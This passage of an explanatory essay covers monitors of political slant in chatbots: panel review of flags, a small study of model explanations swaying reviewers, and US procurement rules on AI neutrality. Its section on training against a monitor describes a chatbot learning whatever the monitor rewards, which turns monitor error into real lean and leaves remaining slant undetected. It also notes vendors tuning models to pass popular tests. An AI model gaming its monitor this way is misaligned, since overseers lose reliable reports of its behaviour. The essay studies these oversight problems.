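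Publishing these rates gives partisans a reason to reject flags they privately accept, because each rejection makes the monitor look worse. Mixing in some deliberately slanted texts would help expose reviewers who do this.

Some flags will still divide the panel, and the overseer can record these as "contested" instead of forcing a vote. A panel of six might call a flag contested unless at least five members agree. This label could be abused, since a company could describe every embarrassing flag as contested and an organised group could make any flag contested by objecting to it. The overseer can make abuse harder by setting the rule in advance, asking for reasons based on the codebook and publishing the share of contested flags. The overseer also shouldn't count contested flags as passes.

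The overseer's response should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A disputed flag may be enough reason to have a second editor read the story, but it seems a poor reason to discipline the reporter or cancel a contract.

### When reviewers read the monitor's reasons

Human review checks a monitor only if the reviewers judge independently, and a monitor's explanations can influence them. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) asked ten people, mostly graduate students, to read ten news texts about immigration and choose one of fourteen frames for each. After the survey locked their answers, they read an explanation of the frame chosen by Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The explanation included a summary of the text, a discussion of at least two frames and an argument for the chosen one. People who had chosen a different frame from the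 model then rated whether they would change their answer, from 1 (definitely no) to 5 (definitely yes).

People had chosen a different frame from the model's in 64 of the 100 cases, and their average answer in those cases was about 2.9, just below the midpoint. The effect varied widely between texts, with averages from 1.33 to 4.33, but only three people answered for each of the two texts at those extremes. For one text, none of the ten participants had chosen the model's frame, and their average answer after reading the explanation was exactly 3. One participant, who had first seen another text as a moral issue, wrote that the explanation "made me think more about the legal consequences".

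People also found the explanations fairly sensible, rating them about 3.9 out of 5 on average across the ten texts. But the researchers had deliberately included five texts on which the model disagreed with the original label. In a larger sample balanced across the frames, the model matched the original label only 36 percent of the time.

The study is small, and people who say they might change a label may not actually change it. Persuasion can also be useful, since an explanation can point out something the reader missed. The researchers did not test explanations for deliberately wrong frames, so they can't tell whether people responded to good arguments or fluent ones.

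Like suggested labels, even good explanations can make a monitor look more accurate than it is. If reviewers would uphold 40 of 100 flags after seeing only the texts, and the explanations persuade them to uphold 20 more, the monitor will seem right 60 percent of the time. The team can measure the monitor's accuracy using the judgments reviewers make before they read the explanation, and decide each case using the better-informed judgments they make afterward.

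### Training a model to satisfy the monitor

A developer can also use a monitor's scores in training. The chatbot writes several answers to a question, the monitor scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the chatbot learns whatever the monitor rewards, including the monitor's standard for balance.

Suppose the monitor places every answer one point too far right. A chatbot trained to score 0 will end up writing answers that are really at −1, and the monitor will score them as balanced. Training will have turned a measurement error into a real lean in the answers people read. If the monitor measures balance by counting paragraphs, the chatbot may learn to give tenants and builders two paragraphs each while making a much stronger case for one of them.

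Training also makes the monitor less useful as a check. Suppose a chatbot's slanted answers fall into ten equally common kinds, and the monitor recognises nine of them. Training could remove those nine, reducing slant by 90 percent. But the monitor would catch none of the remaining slant, so its detection rate from before the training would no longer apply, and every flag it still raised would be a false alarm.

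A developer can limit the damage by testing the chatbot with a monitor that wasn't used in training, as Phan and colleagues did. But their two graders used the same list of techniques, so a different codebook or a mixed panel of people would be a more independent check.

### A neutrality rule in government contracts

The American government now makes political neutrality a condition of buying language models. In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told federal agencies how to carry out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending.

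The memo sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The memo doesn't define "dogma" or set a limit on slant. Because the rule covers only intentional acts, it is also hard to check with a monitor, which has access to a model's answers but not to its developer's motives.

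Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may ask for more, including the model's standing instructions and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo's example is paired prompts on political topics, the design Anthropic uses. Under the memo, agencies are to make the requirements a condition of payment, so they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

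Agencies have applied it differently. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, comes close to a rule on slanted framing. Its contract clause bars models from intentionally embedding "partisan framing" in answers to general factual questions. The contractor runs bias tests, gives the department summaries on request and checks its own compliance every year. If the contractor fails to fix a violation, the department can withhold payment.

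Under the clause, a model's default answers also must not disadvantage any "viewpoint". A literal reading would include the view that vaccines are dangerous, and protecting that view is hard to reconcile with the clause's accuracy requirement.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, softened its proposed clause after the first draft. That draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a dogma and let the government test models with its own benchmarks without having to disclose them. The June draft required the agency to disclose a benchmark only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

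*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause, which took effect on October 19. The clause drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon followed on October 20 with template contract language that its branches can adapt. Compliance with the White House rules is mandatory there too.

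GSA's automated tests would amount to a monitor, so even a low error rate could produce many false flags. If a test wrongly flags 2 percent of fair answers, a model that gives 10,000 fair answers will get about 200 flags. An official looking for a reason to suspend a model could therefore find one in almost any set of results.

The main complaint about memo M-26-04 is that vendors assess their own products. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) points out that an earlier procurement memo required independent evaluation, while M-26-04 does not mention it. Users' complaints typically go to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them. Agencies need to change existing contracts only where "practicable", and most of the large AI companies already had contracts. Hickok adds that companies can tune their models to do well on popular tests, much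 as a developer can train a chatbot to satisfy a monitor.

The Department of Energy's guidance mentions independent testing, but its contract clause leaves the tests to the contractor. Vendors reply that many of them only resell or host someone else's model. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) quotes a contractors' coalition saying that such companies "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

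Government testing would remove the vendor's conflict of interest, but the government has its own political interests. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could label content "ideological" as a pretext for refusing to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause still leaves some room for political misuse, though less than the drafts did.

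Uneven enforcement is another risk. Hickok says that civil society groups, including her own, warned the budget office that xAI's model Grok broke the president's order. They cited conspiratorial claims about South Africa in its output, and apparent scepticism about the Holocaust's death toll. She writes that by March 2026 the administration was still expanding its use of Grok.

### Who writes the codebook

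Whoever runs a monitor usually writes its codebook. OpenAI decided what counts as a legitimate viewpoint for its grader, Anthropic decided which pairs of requests deserve equal treatment, and a federal agency that tests for "ideological content" has to define that term.

Part of this work is technical. Researchers can test whether a rule is clear enough for different people to apply, or whether a monitor following it misses more slant on one side. But no test can show whether a report on the rent cap should give both sides equal space, follow the council's vote or follow the evidence. Each option helps some people in the dispute and hurts others, so the choice is partly political. The choice of examples is partly political too. The president's order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma, and a later president could name something else.

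Publishing a codebook and inviting objections makes the choice easier to challenge. GSA took two rounds of public comments, received more than 75 in the second, and removed much of the language that commenters had called vague. That process gave most influence to organisations with the time and lawyers to respond, and the agency still made the final decision.

An overseer can also apply more than one standard of balance. If a report comes out slanted towards tenants whether it is judged by equal space, the council's vote or the evidence, the editor can act without choosing among those standards. If the verdict changes with the standard, the monitor can show the result under each. Someone still has to choose which standards to include, and a tenants' organiser or a landlord whose idea of balance is missing will have good reason to ask why.
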